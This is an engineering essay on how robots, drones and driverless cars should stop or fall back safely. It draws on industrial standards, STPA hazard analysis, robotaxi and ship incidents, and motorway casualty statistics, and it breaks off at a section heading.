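# When an Emergency Stop Causes Harm: Planning Fallback Behaviour for Robots in Open Environments

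## What an emergency stop does and when it is safe

An emergency stop is a command, from a person or the machine itself, that ends motion or removes power as fast as the design allows. In a factory it is nearly always the right response to trouble. But stopping a driverless car, drone or walking robot can injure people, block others or strand a passenger. Designers of these robots have to plan a fallback, which is what the robot does when it cannot or should not continue its task, and an immediate halt is only one option.

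When an industrial arm loses power, brakes hold its joints in place and the factory loses some production. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, the US workplace regulator's manual for its inspectors, describes how fences, interlocked gates, light curtains or safety mats usually keep workers away from the arm while it runs automatically. If somebody does walk in, the arm normally goes to a safe state, a condition in which it poses no unreasonable risk given where it is and who is nearby.

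On the evening of 31 March 2026, a driverless taxi from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped suddenly on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road in Wuhan, China, and could not move on (Wang, 2026, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*). City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* reports that the passenger, a man surnamed Lu, spent nearly two hours in the middle of the road while large trucks sped past on both sides. The car's SOS function did not help him.

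The arm and the taxi did the same thing. What made one stop harmless and the other frightening was everything around the machine.

### The three stop categories

Engineers classify stops as category 0, 1 or 2 according to what happens to the power. Universal Robots' *Glossary* defines these categories for users of its robot arms. In a category 0 stop, the robot loses power at once. Each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path, which is why Universal Robots calls the stop uncontrolled. A category 1 stop is controlled. The power stays on while the arm slows down along its path, and goes off when the arm stands still. A category 2 stop is also controlled, but the power stays on afterwards and the control system checks that the arm keeps its position.

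Category 2 suits routine interruptions. OSHA's example is an arm that stops when a sensor detects a worker in its space, then resumes by itself once the worker has left. According to the trade magazine Control Design, category 2 cannot be used as an emergency stop, so the choice is between categories 0 and 1. In the magazine's examples, a fire calls for category 0, while a machine that holds a sheet of material under tension calls for category 1 because an abrupt loss of power could tear the sheet and damage the equipment.

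Factory engineers also use "emergency stop" more narrowly than other people do. For them, a person triggers an emergency stop, usually with a red button, while a sensor triggers a "protective stop". *Safety manual for robot*, hosted on ManualsLib, lists a separate input for each. A driverless car often has nobody at a button, so the wider sense, which includes stops that the machine commands itself, is more useful.

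The choice of category matters a great deal for a legged robot. Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service*, part of the developer documentation for the four-legged robot Spot, offers two ways of stopping, which correspond roughly to categories 0 and 1. The first cuts motor power immediately, while the second has the robot try to halt and sit down before cutting power. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* recommends the second where possible, because an abrupt cut makes the robot drop. The robot also turns its motors off if it does not receive a timely signal from the computer that supervises the stop, so a broken connection can cause a stop that nobody ordered.

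The research robot Kangaroo has only an abrupt emergency stop. The *Emergency Halt Procedure* in its documentation warns that pressing the button makes the legs go limp and the robot collapse under its own weight, and tells users to secure the robot to a crane or other support first. A stop that requires such support is workable in a laboratory, where the crane is already there, but would be little use on a pavement.

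### The rule against creating new hazards

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard for emergency stops, requires the stop to end hazardous movement "without creating additional hazards". The EU's Machinery Regulation (EUR-Lex, 2026) uses almost the same phrase and adds that a power cut must not cause the machine to drop a moving part or anything it is holding. ISO also notes that some equipment, such as a magnetic chuck, may have to keep running after the stop. A magnetic chuck grips a workpiece by magnetism and may let go if it loses power.

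Both texts allow for cases where standing still is the wrong response. The EU regulation lets the emergency device trigger "safeguard movements" where necessary, and the ISO standard allows the stop to include a reversal of motion. Both also exempt machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. The idea that a machine may have to move to become safe therefore did not originate with the driverless-car industry.

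One of ISO's requirements is much harder to carry over to open environments. The designer must ensure that a person deciding whether to press the button does not have to consider the effects of stopping. A frightened worker has no time to do that, but in a factory the designer can work out the effects in advance, knowing the machine, the floor and the fence. On a public road, the effects depend on the lane, the speed of the vehicle behind and perhaps the passenger's health, which no designer knows beforehand. A person or software therefore has to weigh the effects at the moment of stopping.

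The rules on restarting are also poorly suited to open environments. Under both ISO and the EU regulation, an emergency stop stays in effect until a person deliberately resets it, and the reset allows the machine to restart but must not start it. In a factory, this prevents a robot arm from starting unexpectedly beside a maintenance worker. Applied literally to a car stopped in a live traffic lane, the same rules would keep the car there until somebody intervened.

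### Three conditions for a safe stop

Stopping is safe when the machine is stable at rest, nothing is moving towards it, and nobody depends on it continuing.

The fenced arm meets all of these conditions, but only because engineers designed for them. It is stable because its brakes hold without power. OSHA's list of hydraulic equipment hazards includes an arm dropping on a worker when a line loses pressure. Nothing approaches the fenced arm because the fence and sensors keep people out. Nobody depends on its next movement except a worker it has trapped, and ISO addresses that case by prohibiting the emergency stop from impairing any function that releases trapped people.

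The taxi on the ring road met only the condition of stability, since it could stand on its wheels indefinitely. But traffic kept coming, and although Wang found no reports of injuries, videos circulating online showed rear-end collisions. The passengers also depended on the cars to take them somewhere they could safely get out. Some left on their own, but The Republic carried reports that others were afraid to because their car had stopped in the middle lane with vehicles passing on both sides.

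The same car could make the same stop in a parking space and meet all three conditions, so it makes little sense to certify stopping as safe for a machine in general. A designer can largely settle in advance whether a stopped machine will be stable, at least if it has wheels. A drone can't come to a stable rest until it lands. The other two conditions depend on what is approaching and who needs the machine to keep going, which can change from one minute to the next.

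Safety engineers have long had to choose between fail-safe and fail-operational designs. A fail-safe machine goes to a safe passive state when something breaks. With the interlocked guards that the EU regulation prescribes, for example, the dangerous parts stop or will not start if a component of the guard fails or is missing. A fail-operational machine keeps working after something breaks, perhaps at reduced performance. A fail-operational car that loses its main electrical supply switches to a backup so that it can still steer and brake its way off the road. Fail-safe design is usually simpler, but it requires a passive state that is actually safe. Where stopping on the spot would leave people in danger, the machine needs enough working equipment to reach somewhere safer, though not necessarily to finish the trip.

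### The vocabulary of vehicle fallback

The standard terms for driverless vehicles come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together can perform the entire driving task "on a sustained basis". The driving task includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road and planning manoeuvres, but not choosing the destination. SAE ranks driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5 and reserves the term ADS for the top three levels. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over when the system signals. At Level 4, the system handles its own fallback within set limits, and at Level 5 it does so without those limits.

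SAE calls these operating limits the "operational design domain", meaning the conditions under which a system is "specifically designed to function", such as places, weather, times of day and types of road. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that works only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour.

SAE defines fallback as the response to a failure that affects driving, or to leaving the operating limits. A human user may take over the driving or bring the vehicle to a stable stop, while an automated driving system (ADS) brings it to a stable stop. SAE treats fallback as a distinct ability, so a system that drives well may still be unable to cope when part of it breaks. In SAE's example of a successful fallback, a Level 4 city vehicle suffers a failure, turns on its hazard lights, moves to the shoulder, parks and calls for help.

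In that illustration, the drive to the shoulder after the failure is a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM). FAME's *Minimal risk manoeuvre*, an entry in an EU-funded glossary of automated transport, places the manoeuvre within the vehicle's operating limits, but SAE allows an ADS to go outside its limits temporarily during fallback. SAE's version seems more realistic because leaving those limits is one of the events that trigger a fallback. For example, if thick fog puts a car outside its limits, the car will have to leave the road in fog.

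The manoeuvre ends in a minimal risk condition (MRC), which the UN's 2026 rules rename a "mitigated risk condition". SAE defines an MRC as a "stable, stopped condition" that follows fallback. A person or the ADS may bring it about to "reduce the risk of a crash" when the trip "cannot or should not be continued".

In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) pointed out that a vehicle in a minimal risk condition is stable and has stopped in order to make a crash less likely, but the risk need not be minimal in any objective sense. He added that J3016 itself excludes safety from its scope. He was writing about a 2023 crash in San Francisco in which a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while pulling over to reach its minimal risk condition.

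SAE's notes support his point. A minimal risk condition may mean leaving the active lanes or stopping "within its current travel path", so a taxi standing in the middle lane of a ring road could qualify. If a failure has completely disabled the ADS, SAE calls a halt in the same spot a "failure mitigation strategy", which it classes as a function of the vehicle and not of the ADS. Wuhan's police attributed the stops there to a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). That phrase would fit either term, and trucks pass just as close to the stopped taxi in both cases.

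Writing for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society in 2022, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith proposed splitting the term "minimal risk condition" in two. The "attainable" condition is the best the vehicle can reach given every constraint, including faults in the automated driving system (ADS). The "expected" condition is what the vehicle should reach given the road and the rest of the vehicle, with no allowance for a faulty or badly designed ADS. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, a stop in the lane may be both the attainable and the expected condition. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors and the car can no longer tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear, a stop in the lane may be all it can attain, but the expected condition is still a stop on the shoulder, and the ADS has failed.

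Smith mainly argues that the existing definition of a minimal risk condition is circular. If the condition is whatever a given system manages to reach, then a system that can only stop in its lane succeeds every time and counts as Level 4. He concedes that it is hard to say where the automated driving system ends and the rest of the vehicle begins, and gives a brake actuator as an example. This is a real difficulty for regulators and courts, but less so for a designer, who can take the expected condition as the target and explain every failure to reach it.

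Even Smith's version is about where the vehicle ends up and the risk of a crash there. It leaves out people who depend on the vehicle continuing but are not in a crash, such as a passenger shut in a car for two hours or a patient in an ambulance that cannot get past. FAME's *Minimal risk condition (MRC)* (2023) goes a little further, because its explanation refers to reducing the risk of a collision "or other loss". The industry is still sorting out its terms. SAE International's *AVSC Information Report on Automated Driving System-Dedicated Vehicle (ADS-DV) Stopped Conditions* (2025), published in December, gives a separate classification of the ways a driverless vehicle can be stopped.

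A designer can therefore satisfy J3016 fully and still leave someone in danger. But driving on with a damaged sensor or a partly working computer may be more dangerous than stopping, and the robot will often have poor information about both risks. This leaves open what the robot should do when neither option is clearly safer.

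## Finding the situations in which stopping causes harm

Before comparing a stop with its alternatives, a designer needs a list of the situations in which stopping could hurt somebody. Some are obvious, such as stopping on a level crossing. Designers find others only by analysing the stop command systematically, much as engineers already analyse brake and sensor failures.

### The stop as a command

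The safety engineers Nancy Leveson and John Thomas describe one suitable method for finding these situations, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in the *STPA Handbook* (2018). Unlike many older methods, which start from a broken part, STPA starts from commands, because a command can do harm even when every part works. A stop command, for example, can leave a car on a level crossing even if its brakes and sensors work perfectly.

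The analysis has four steps. First, the analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, which are system states that could lead to those losses. Second, they draw a diagram of who or what commands what. Third, they identify the commands that would be unsafe. Fourth, they look for reasons why a person or a computer might give those commands.

*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) lists four ways a controller's commands can be unsafe. The controller may fail to give a needed command or give one that causes a hazard. It may also give a command too early, too late or out of order, or end it too soon or keep it on too long. Every entry must also state the context. In the example in *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (Thomas, 2023), a computer commands a shift to "park" while the vehicle is moving. The same shift is harmless in a parked car, so the entry would be useless without "while the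 vehicle is moving".

A hazard entry for stopping needs to include the context, as in "the robot stops on the tram rails", because "the robot stops" is not a hazard by itself. STPA has no separate column for a stop in the wrong place, since it treats this as a stop command given in a bad context. But mobile robots stop in the wrong place often enough that it should have its own row in the table.

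For example, a knee-high delivery robot travelling at 1.5 metres per second needs eight seconds to cross a 12-metre-wide street at traffic lights. Its own software gives most of the stop commands, but a remote assistant can also give one, and a passer-by can trigger one by pressing a button on the lid.

| How the command goes wrong | Unsafe control action | What can happen | What the design needs |
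|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | The software does not hold the robot at the kerb when less than eight seconds of green remain | Traffic starts while the robot is still in the road | A comparison of time left and time needed before the robot leaves the kerb |
| Given when not needed | The software stops the robot in mid-lane for a drifting plastic bag | A driver swerves and hits a cyclist | A second look at reduced speed before a stop in a lane |
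| Too early | The software stops the robot in the near lane for a car in the far lane | The robot waits in traffic when it could have waited on the traffic island | A choice of waiting place before the robot sets off |
| Too late | The software stops the robot when its front is already in the path of a turning van | The van hits a robot that could have stopped a metre earlier or got clear | A calculated last point at which stopping still keeps the robot out of the van's path |
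| Out of order | The software cuts motor power before the parking brake engages on a slope | The robot rolls into a lane or a pedestrian | Confirmation from the brake before the power goes off |
| Ended too soon | The software releases the stop while a child crouches below the sensors' view | The robot pushes the child over | A check that the space ahead is clear, including close to the ground |
| Kept on too long | The software holds the stop after the danger has passed because a remote assistant has not answered | The lights change and traffic starts around the robot | A time limit, and a way off the road that the robot has already checked |
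| Wrong place | A passer-by presses the button while the robot is in front of a fire engine | The fire engine has to wait | Wheels that people can release so that they can push the robot aside |

In the bottom two rows, the robot does what its designers intended, so a search for broken parts would miss both. Something close to the last row happened in Hollywood in 2025, when a food delivery robot hesitated while crossing a road and blocked a fire truck (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, *When Stopping Fails*, 2026).

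The final step is to explain how each entry could happen. Thomas recommends starting with a few broad explanations, looking for a solution to each, and adding detail only where there is none. Suppose the delivery robot stays in the road too long. Its software may not have detected that the danger has passed, it may lack permission to move, or the wheels may not respond to its commands. A time limit on the wait solves the permission problem, but the design also needs a way for people to push the robot if its wheels don't respond.

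STPA gives no probabilities, so a designer can't tell from a table like this one which row deserves the most money. It also covers only the contexts that the analysts think of, though records of what has already gone wrong can help them think of more.

### Five kinds of harm

Stopping can cause five kinds of harm. The machine may fall or drop what it holds, people may run into it, or it may block somebody's way. It may also strand the people inside or expose them to attackers, or abandon a task that becomes dangerous if left unfinished.

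Falls are mostly a risk for machines that need power to stay up, such as the Amazon delivery drones that crashed in testing after their motors cut out in flight.

With cars, the usual worry is a collision. San Francisco's transport agency (SFMTA) and other city bodies warned the state regulator in *Protest of Waymo LLC Tier 3 Advice Letter* (2023) that an unexpected stop in a traffic lane can cause rear-end crashes. It can also make other drivers brake hard, change lanes abruptly or veer into bike lanes and crosswalks. Videos from the Wuhan outage showed such rear-end collisions. The stopped car need not be involved in the crash. By May 2023, in SFMTA's *San Francisco Comments on the Draft Resolution* (2023), the city was reporting crashes between other vehicles that driverless cars had affected. An assessor who looks only at damage to the robot would miss these crashes.

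San Francisco also has the fullest early record of robots getting in people's way. From late May 2022, managers in the city's emergency department noticed 911 calls about driverless cars standing in traffic lanes. The blockages seemed to last from minutes to hours, and callers described drivers using the sidewalk to get around a disabled car. Cruise and Waymo were then the two companies running driverless taxis in the city, and most of the stopped cars reported that year belonged to Cruise.

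The risk was greatest for fire crews. By the end of May 2023, fire department staff had written reports on 18 incidents in which driverless cars interfered with emergency operations, and the department's leaders said there had been more. On 25 April, for example, a Waymo car blocked a fire truck's path in the Glen Park neighbourhood. The city argued that these incidents exposed firefighters and the public to risk beyond that of the emergencies themselves.

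Tandon and colleagues describe a similar case in Austin, Texas, in 2026, when a robotaxi stopped in the road and blocked an ambulance crew responding to a shooting in which three people died and 14 went to hospital. First responders had to steer the car away by hand. Tandon and colleagues do not attribute any of the deaths to the delay, and such a link would be very hard to establish. Even without one, a designer can see that a minute's delay matters far more for an ambulance than for a commuter.

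SFMTA also listed less dramatic cases of blocking, in which cars reached a minimal risk condition in a traffic lane and trapped drivers who had parked at the kerb.

The most common harm to people inside the vehicle is being stranded, as happened to the passenger who spent nearly two hours on Wuhan's ring road. Stopping can also leave passengers exposed to an attacker. If the software always stops for a person in front of the car, anyone on foot can hold the car in place by standing there. A human driver who felt threatened might reverse or edge past, but the software may detect only a pedestrian at close range and so stay stopped. The passenger then has to choose between sitting in a trapped car and getting out beside the attacker.

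The corresponding STPA entry would be "the software keeps the car stopped while somebody threatens the passenger". The software might do this because the car's outward-facing sensors may not distinguish a threat from a pedestrian waiting to cross. The passenger usually knows, so the design needs a quick way for them to report a threat. Deciding what the car should then do is harder, since driving at a person is rarely acceptable.

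Of the harms that stopping can cause, car designers are most likely to overlook an unfinished task, because a car trip can usually end early without much damage. But stopping a pump can let a tunnel flood, and stopping a ship's engines can let it drift onto rocks, as nearly happened to the cruise ship Viking Sky in 2019 after its engines shut down automatically.

A single stop can cause several of these harms at once, as it did in Wuhan.

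### Machines that need power to stay stable

A parked car needs no energy to stay in place, whereas a standing two-legged robot is always correcting small leans. The simplest model of the robot is a rigid pole with all its mass at height h. Once the centre of mass is a horizontal distance x beyond the edge of the foot, it accelerates outwards at (g/h)x, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, so the robot falls faster as it leans further. With the mass 0.9 metres up, an overhang of 1 centimetre grows to 30 centimetres in about 1.2 seconds, which gives a bystander little more than a second to get out of the way.

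That calculation assumes the joints lock. If they go limp instead, the robot folds up where it stands, as the research robot Kangaroo does. Locked joints can keep a four-legged robot upright when all its feet are on flat ground, but not when the power fails mid-stride or on a staircase.

It is usually better for a legged robot to sit or crouch before its power is cut, as Boston Dynamics recommends for Spot. But a controlled descent needs a working battery, motors and balance software for a few more seconds, and a problem with one of these may be the reason for the stop. So the designer also has to plan for a fall. That may mean keeping people further away than the robot is tall or, where that isn't possible, having the robot walk in a low crouch.

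Existing standards leave a gap here. According to a proposal for a new standard on the website of BSI, the British standards body, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively. The standards for industrial robots do not address the risks of moving around, and the standard for service robots does not apply in industrial settings.

The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill the gap. By June 2026 it had reached consultation on a committee draft, an early stage. The draft covers industrial mobile robots that "could become unstable in the absence of power", whether they have two legs, four legs or balancing wheels. A second part will cover how companies deploy these robots in particular applications.

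Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US trade association A3, described falls after a loss of power as one of the new risks that the ISO safety standard for humanoid robots has to address. She said that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were taking part in the work and aimed to publish the standard in about May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026).

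Humanoid robots are arriving before ISO 25785-1 is finished. In October, an official at China's industry ministry said the country had produced more than 40,000 of them in the first half of 2026 and expected to pass 100,000 for the year, Global Times reported in *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026). Even a finished standard would not settle how a humanoid should stop in a shopping centre, because ISO limits it to workplaces that bar or restrict public access.

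The draft also excludes flying robots, for which the problem is more severe. If a drone with rotors loses all thrust at 60 metres, it hits the ground in about 3.5 seconds at roughly 120 kilometres per hour, ignoring air resistance. For a drone, "stop" can mean at least five different things, each of which depends on different equipment.

For a drone, hovering is the closest option to an ordinary halt. It gives the software or a remote operator time to choose the next action, but it drains the battery, and the drone drifts without a reliable position estimate. Flying back to base requires navigation, enough charge and a clear route, and a crane may block the direct path. Landing immediately uses less energy, but there may be a motorway, a lake or a crowd below.

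A parachute can still work after the motors have failed, but it needs some height to open, the rotors have to stop so that they do not catch the lines, and the wind determines where the drone lands. Cutting the motors without a parachute makes sense once the drone is on the ground, but in the air it is a last resort, for example when a drone no longer responds to control and is heading for a crowd while the ground below it is empty.

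These options also draw on the same battery. A drone that hovers while waiting for a lost radio link to return may use up the charge it needed to fly home, and then the charge it needed to choose a landing place. In STPA terms, the software has kept the drone hovering too long. A fixed-wing drone usually can't hover, but it can glide for a while without power, which gives it some choice of where to come down.

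When a robot supports a person, stopping it can make the person fall. A powered exoskeleton, for example, is a motorized frame worn on the legs to help with walking. If it goes limp mid-step, the wearer suddenly has to carry the weight the motors were carrying, but may be wearing the device because they can't. If it locks, the wearer can't put out a foot to recover and may topple with the frame. A slow, damped bend at the knees may be safer than either, provided there is something behind the wearer to sit on.

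If a robot stops while lifting a patient from a bed, brakes that hold without power will keep the patient from falling but leave them hanging in a sling until help comes. The robot therefore also needs a way for a carer to lower the patient by hand. Designers should test stops on such machines with a realistic load and at the worst moment of the movement, since a test with an empty sling would not reveal the problem. The ISO draft excludes worn and ridden robots, and ISO points to the service-robot standard, ISO 13482, for machines used outside industry.

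### Two older answers, from trains and ships

Railway engineers faced a similar problem with the passenger alarm handle. If a passenger pulls it after seeing a fire and the brakes come on at once, the train may stop in a tunnel, where smoke collects and rescuers struggle to reach it. The Railway News article *UIC 541-5 Defines Passenger Train Brakes Standards, Including EP & EBO* describes the remedy, an emergency brake override that lets the driver cancel the passenger's stop command.

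Railway News' *EN 16334* explains that, under the European standard for passenger alarms, the emergency brake comes on a short delay after the alarm is triggered. During the delay, the driver can override the brake if the train is in a tunnel or on a viaduct. According to the standard's scope in BSI's *Railway applications. Passenger alarm system*, the train stops automatically if the alarm goes off at a platform or if the driver does not acknowledge it.

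As with the factory button, the frightened passenger does not have to weigh the effects of stopping, because the driver, who knows where the train is, does that. The train still stops if the driver does not respond, and at a platform, where people can get off, it stops without waiting for the driver's decision. The designer of a driverless robot has to find another way to judge the effects of stopping.

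Ships are a harder case, because the stop command may come from a device that protects the engine. Viking Sky was crossing Hustadvika, a notoriously dangerous stretch of the Norwegian coast, in a storm on 23 March 2019 with 1,374 people on board. One of its four diesel generators was out of service. The generators powered the propellers, and each had a protection system that shut it down if its lubricating oil pressure stayed critically low for four seconds, a delay meant to prevent shutdowns over brief fluctuations.

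According to the official Norwegian investigation report, *Loss of propulsion and near grounding of Viking Sky* (NSIA, 2024), the oil level in the tanks was too low and the ship's motion let air into the suction pipes. At 13:45 two generators shut down. The engineers restarted one, but less than three minutes later both running generators shut down and the ship lost propulsion and steering. It drifted towards the shore at about 4 knots, dragging both anchors.

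Getting the ship going again took 39 minutes. About 1,000 alarms sounded in the first ten seconds, and nothing distinguished the critical ones from the rest. Restarted engines shut down again because the low-pressure alarm was still active. After adding oil, the engineers had to reset the alarm both at the engine and in the control room, and some attempts failed because they did this in the wrong order. They had never practised recovering from a blackout without a standby generator. NSIA estimated that the ship came within its own length of running aground, and found that the first helicopter and the first tug would both have arrived too late.

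US Coast Guard regulations try to prevent this kind of shutdown. *Vital System Automation*, in the eCFR, forbids an automatic safety trip that would shut down a ship's propulsion if a "limit control" offers a safe alternative. A limit control restricts how hard the machine works without stopping it. If the propulsion trip system fails, the preferred result is that the engine keeps running as it was and an alarm sounds. Crews must also have a manual control that can override the automatic one.

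The evidence does not show that an override would have saved Viking Sky. Eight minutes before the first shutdowns, the protection systems had already reduced the load on one generator, which is something like a limit control. The low pressure was also real, and the engine manufacturer told NSIA that even a short intake of air can severely damage an engine. Keeping the engines running might have given the ship a few more minutes of thrust, or it might have wrecked them permanently. The investigators attributed the accident mainly to the low oil levels. The Norwegian Maritime Authority's *Response to the NSIA report on the Viking Sky incident* rejects some of the report's conclusions and recommendations but does not dispute that the oil was low.

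The accident more firmly supports a narrower lesson, that the hazard analysis of a stop should include how people undo it under stress, possibly with the fault still present. Requiring a deliberate reset makes sense in a factory, but on the drifting ship, resetting used up time that the crew barely had.

### What incident collections can show

To collect public cases of harmful stopping, Tandon and colleagues searched news reports, city filings, court documents and a legislative hearing, and compiled a table of 11 entries from 2022 to 2026. For each entry, they suggested an improvement and named the part of the driving system that seemed to have failed: perception (detecting and recognising things), planning (choosing what to do) or control (carrying it out). Many entries have two of these labels. Control appears in seven entries, planning in six and perception in five.

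They conclude that driverless vehicles need to understand people better, including police gestures and spoken instructions. This fits several of the cases well, especially those in which an officer stood beside a car that would not move. The labels are weaker evidence, because a video of a delivery robot in front of a fire truck does not show whether the robot failed to detect the truck or detected it and stopped because of it. These faults need opposite repairs, and only the robot's internal records could show which one occurred.

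Some of the table's 11 entries are closer to missed stops than harmful ones, because the vehicle should have halted or stayed put. In one, driverless cars drove through emergency scenes and into downed wires, and in another, a car drove away from police officers during a vehicle stop. A designer who counted these entries as arguments against stopping would draw the wrong conclusion.

Readers also cannot tell from such a table how often harmful stops happen. Five of the entries come from the same hearing. One entry covers about ten robotaxis that stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach, while another summarises repeated stops in front of buses and streetcars, so an entry may stand for one event or for dozens. Tandon and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is small and that no central reporting system exists. They say they aimed for a representative sample, but nobody can check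 whether they got one without a fuller record. The table includes no cases of threatened passengers, but this is little evidence of how often passengers are threatened.

San Francisco's monthly counts are only a rough measure of how often stopping causes harm. SFMTA recorded 24 reported incidents involving driverless cars in January 2023, 29 in February, 93 in March and 87 in April. Waymo was expanding its driverless service at the time, so part of the rise may reflect more driving. The counts also include incidents other than stops, such as erratic driving and cars entering construction sites. The city compiled them while arguing for limits on both companies' expansion, which gave it a reason to look hard for incidents.

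However, the city never learned of many stops. SFMTA pointed out that most known stops happened late at night, when few people were around, and that many witnesses would not think to call 911 about a stationary car. Stops that prevented a crash are even less likely to appear in reports, because nobody reports an avoided collision.

To estimate a rate, an analyst would need a record of every stop, harmful or not, and the distance the fleet had driven. To judge severity, they would also need to know where each car stood, for how long and whom it held up. In January 2023 the city asked the regulator to start collecting some of this data: how often the cars made unplanned stops in traffic, how many lanes they blocked and for how long.

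## Comparing the harm of stopping with the harm of continuing

Suppose a driverless car on a motorway has lost a sensor and its software has correctly diagnosed the fault. The car can stop in its lane and wait for help, or drive on slowly to a refuge, such as a hard shoulder or lay-by, where it can stop out of moving traffic. With the fault established, the designer wants the response that is likely to hurt fewer people.

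The harm of stopping grows with the wait. Each minute brings some chance that another vehicle hits the car, and some harm to the people it blocks, such as a driver who crashes at the back of the queue or a patient in a delayed ambulance. The harm of driving on comes mainly from the chance that the damaged car crashes before it reaches the refuge. As formulas:

harm of stopping = T × (p × s + b)

harm of driving on = q × r

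T is the number of minutes until somebody protects or removes the car. The chance per minute that another vehicle hits it is p, and s is the average number of deaths and serious injuries in such a collision. The harm per minute to people the car blocks is b. For the drive to the refuge, q is the chance of a crash and r is the average number of deaths and serious injuries if one happens. The two harms are equal when

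T = (q × r) ÷ (p × s + b)

If help will take longer than that to arrive, driving on does less harm. Multiplying p by T overstates the chance of a collision, but the error is negligible when the chance is small.

Finding the inputs for this comparison is much harder than calculating the result. England has better data on ordinary cars than San Francisco had on driverless ones, partly because of a long public argument about motorways without hard shoulders.

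### Stopped vehicles on England's motorways

National Highways, the government-owned company that runs England's motorways and major A-roads, has turned the hard shoulder into a permanent traffic lane on some of its busiest motorways. A driver who breaks down there must either reach an emergency area (a lay-by beside the road) or stop in a live lane. Radar detects stopped vehicles, and control-room staff can lower the speed limit or close a lane by showing a red X on overhead signs.

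These "all lane running" roads are one type of "smart motorway". Another type, the controlled motorway, has variable speed limits and overhead signs but keeps its hard shoulder. Conventional motorways have a hard shoulder but no variable speed limits.

National Highways' *2024 Road safety performance overview*, published in March 2026, gives casualty and collision rates for 2020 to 2024. The rates below are per hundred million vehicle miles.

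| | No hard shoulder | Conventional | Controlled, with hard shoulder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths and serious injuries, stopped vehicle involved | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Deaths and serious injuries, moving vehicles only | 1.09 | 1.24 | 1.23 |
| All deaths and serious injuries | 1.22 | 1.35 | 1.30 |
| Injury collisions, stopped vehicle involved | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Injury collisions, moving vehicles only | 4.75 | 4.50 | 6.40 |

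Collisions involving stopped vehicles are rare but unusually severe. Across the whole network, including A-roads, they account for 4.1% of injury collisions but 7.2% of deaths and serious injuries. On motorways without a shoulder, the rates work out to about 0.6 deaths and serious injuries per injury collision with a stopped vehicle, compared with 0.23 when all the vehicles were moving.

The table also shows how a road without a shoulder can have more stopped-vehicle collisions but a lower overall casualty rate. Compared with conventional motorways, these roads have 0.03 more deaths and serious injuries from collisions with stopped vehicles, but 0.15 fewer from all other collisions.

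This difference doesn't show that removing the shoulder made the roads safer. Motorways without a shoulder also differ from conventional ones in other ways, including congestion. National Highways' *Smart motorways stocktake* (2024) reports that police recorded speed-related factors in 42% of collisions on roads without a shoulder and 49% on conventional motorways, where they also recorded fatigue more often than on any other type of road. Speed control may explain part of the difference, but controlled motorways have it too, and their casualty rate for moving vehicles is almost the same as on conventional motorways.

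The overall advantage is also recent. In the stocktake's figures for 2018 to 2022, the two rates were almost equal, at 1.38 without a shoulder and 1.39 on conventional motorways. National Highways cannot yet test such differences for statistical significance, because police forces have changed how they record serious injuries. It can test the rates of injury collisions, and it found strong evidence that these are higher on roads without a shoulder than on conventional motorways, for both stopped and moving vehicles.

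Motoring organisations object mainly to what happens after a breakdown. IAM RoadSmart, a road-safety charity, pointed out that the rate of fatal and serious collisions with stopped vehicles on motorways without a shoulder was "almost double" the rate on conventional motorways. This matches the stocktake's figures for 2018 to 2022, which were 0.19 without a shoulder and 0.10 on conventional motorways. The five-year rate without a shoulder has since fallen to 0.13, and the rate for 2024 alone was 0.07. National Highways warns against drawing conclusions from the fall, since a handful of collisions can change the figure.

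In the AA's *Smart Motorways 2026* (2026), Edmund King, president of the breakdown organisation, described a driver who breaks down in a live lane as "a sitting duck". The AA puts the risk of death or serious injury after a breakdown at about three times as high on roads without a shoulder. That figure cannot be checked against National Highways' rates, which are per mile driven rather than per breakdown.

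The AA also reviewed 16 evaluations of smart motorways that National Highways released in February 2026. Its *AA analysis of smart motorway reports 2026* (2026) reports that deaths and serious injuries rose by about a third on one stretch of the M3 after it lost its shoulder. On the M25, they fell only marginally on a stretch without a shoulder but significantly on the stretches at either end, which had kept theirs. Those two stretches had also gained extra lanes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the shoulder. Highways Magazine's *AA analysis suggests smart motorways missing targets* adds that 15 of the 16 schemes were meeting or exceeding their safety objectives after five years.

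National Highways stressed in its reply to critics, *The safety of smart motorways* (2025), that smart motorways have fewer deaths and serious injuries per mile than conventional ones, and that only 4% of collisions involve a stopped vehicle. When newspapers reported that smart motorways had nearly three times the breakdown rate of conventional ones, the company attributed the difference to radar, which it said detects more of the breakdowns (*Statistics in media reports are not a reliable indicator*, 2025).

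The company makes a good point about detection. Its overall casualty rate can help a driver choose between two roads before setting off, since most journeys do not include a breakdown, but it is the wrong number for a car that has already broken down. The designer of that car needs to know how dangerous it is for it to be stationary in a live lane, which is what the motoring organisations are asking about.

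The RAC, another breakdown organisation, concedes in *National Highways report reveals smart highways not delivering financial benefits* that a hard shoulder is not safe either, but calls it "far safer" than a live lane. According to National Highways, 391 people died on motorways from 2020 to 2024, 23 of them in collisions in which a vehicle was entering, leaving or standing on a hard shoulder. Nobody died in an emergency area on a smart motorway in those years. This is encouraging, but a fair comparison would need the number of vehicles that stopped in each kind of place.

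### How long a stopped car waits

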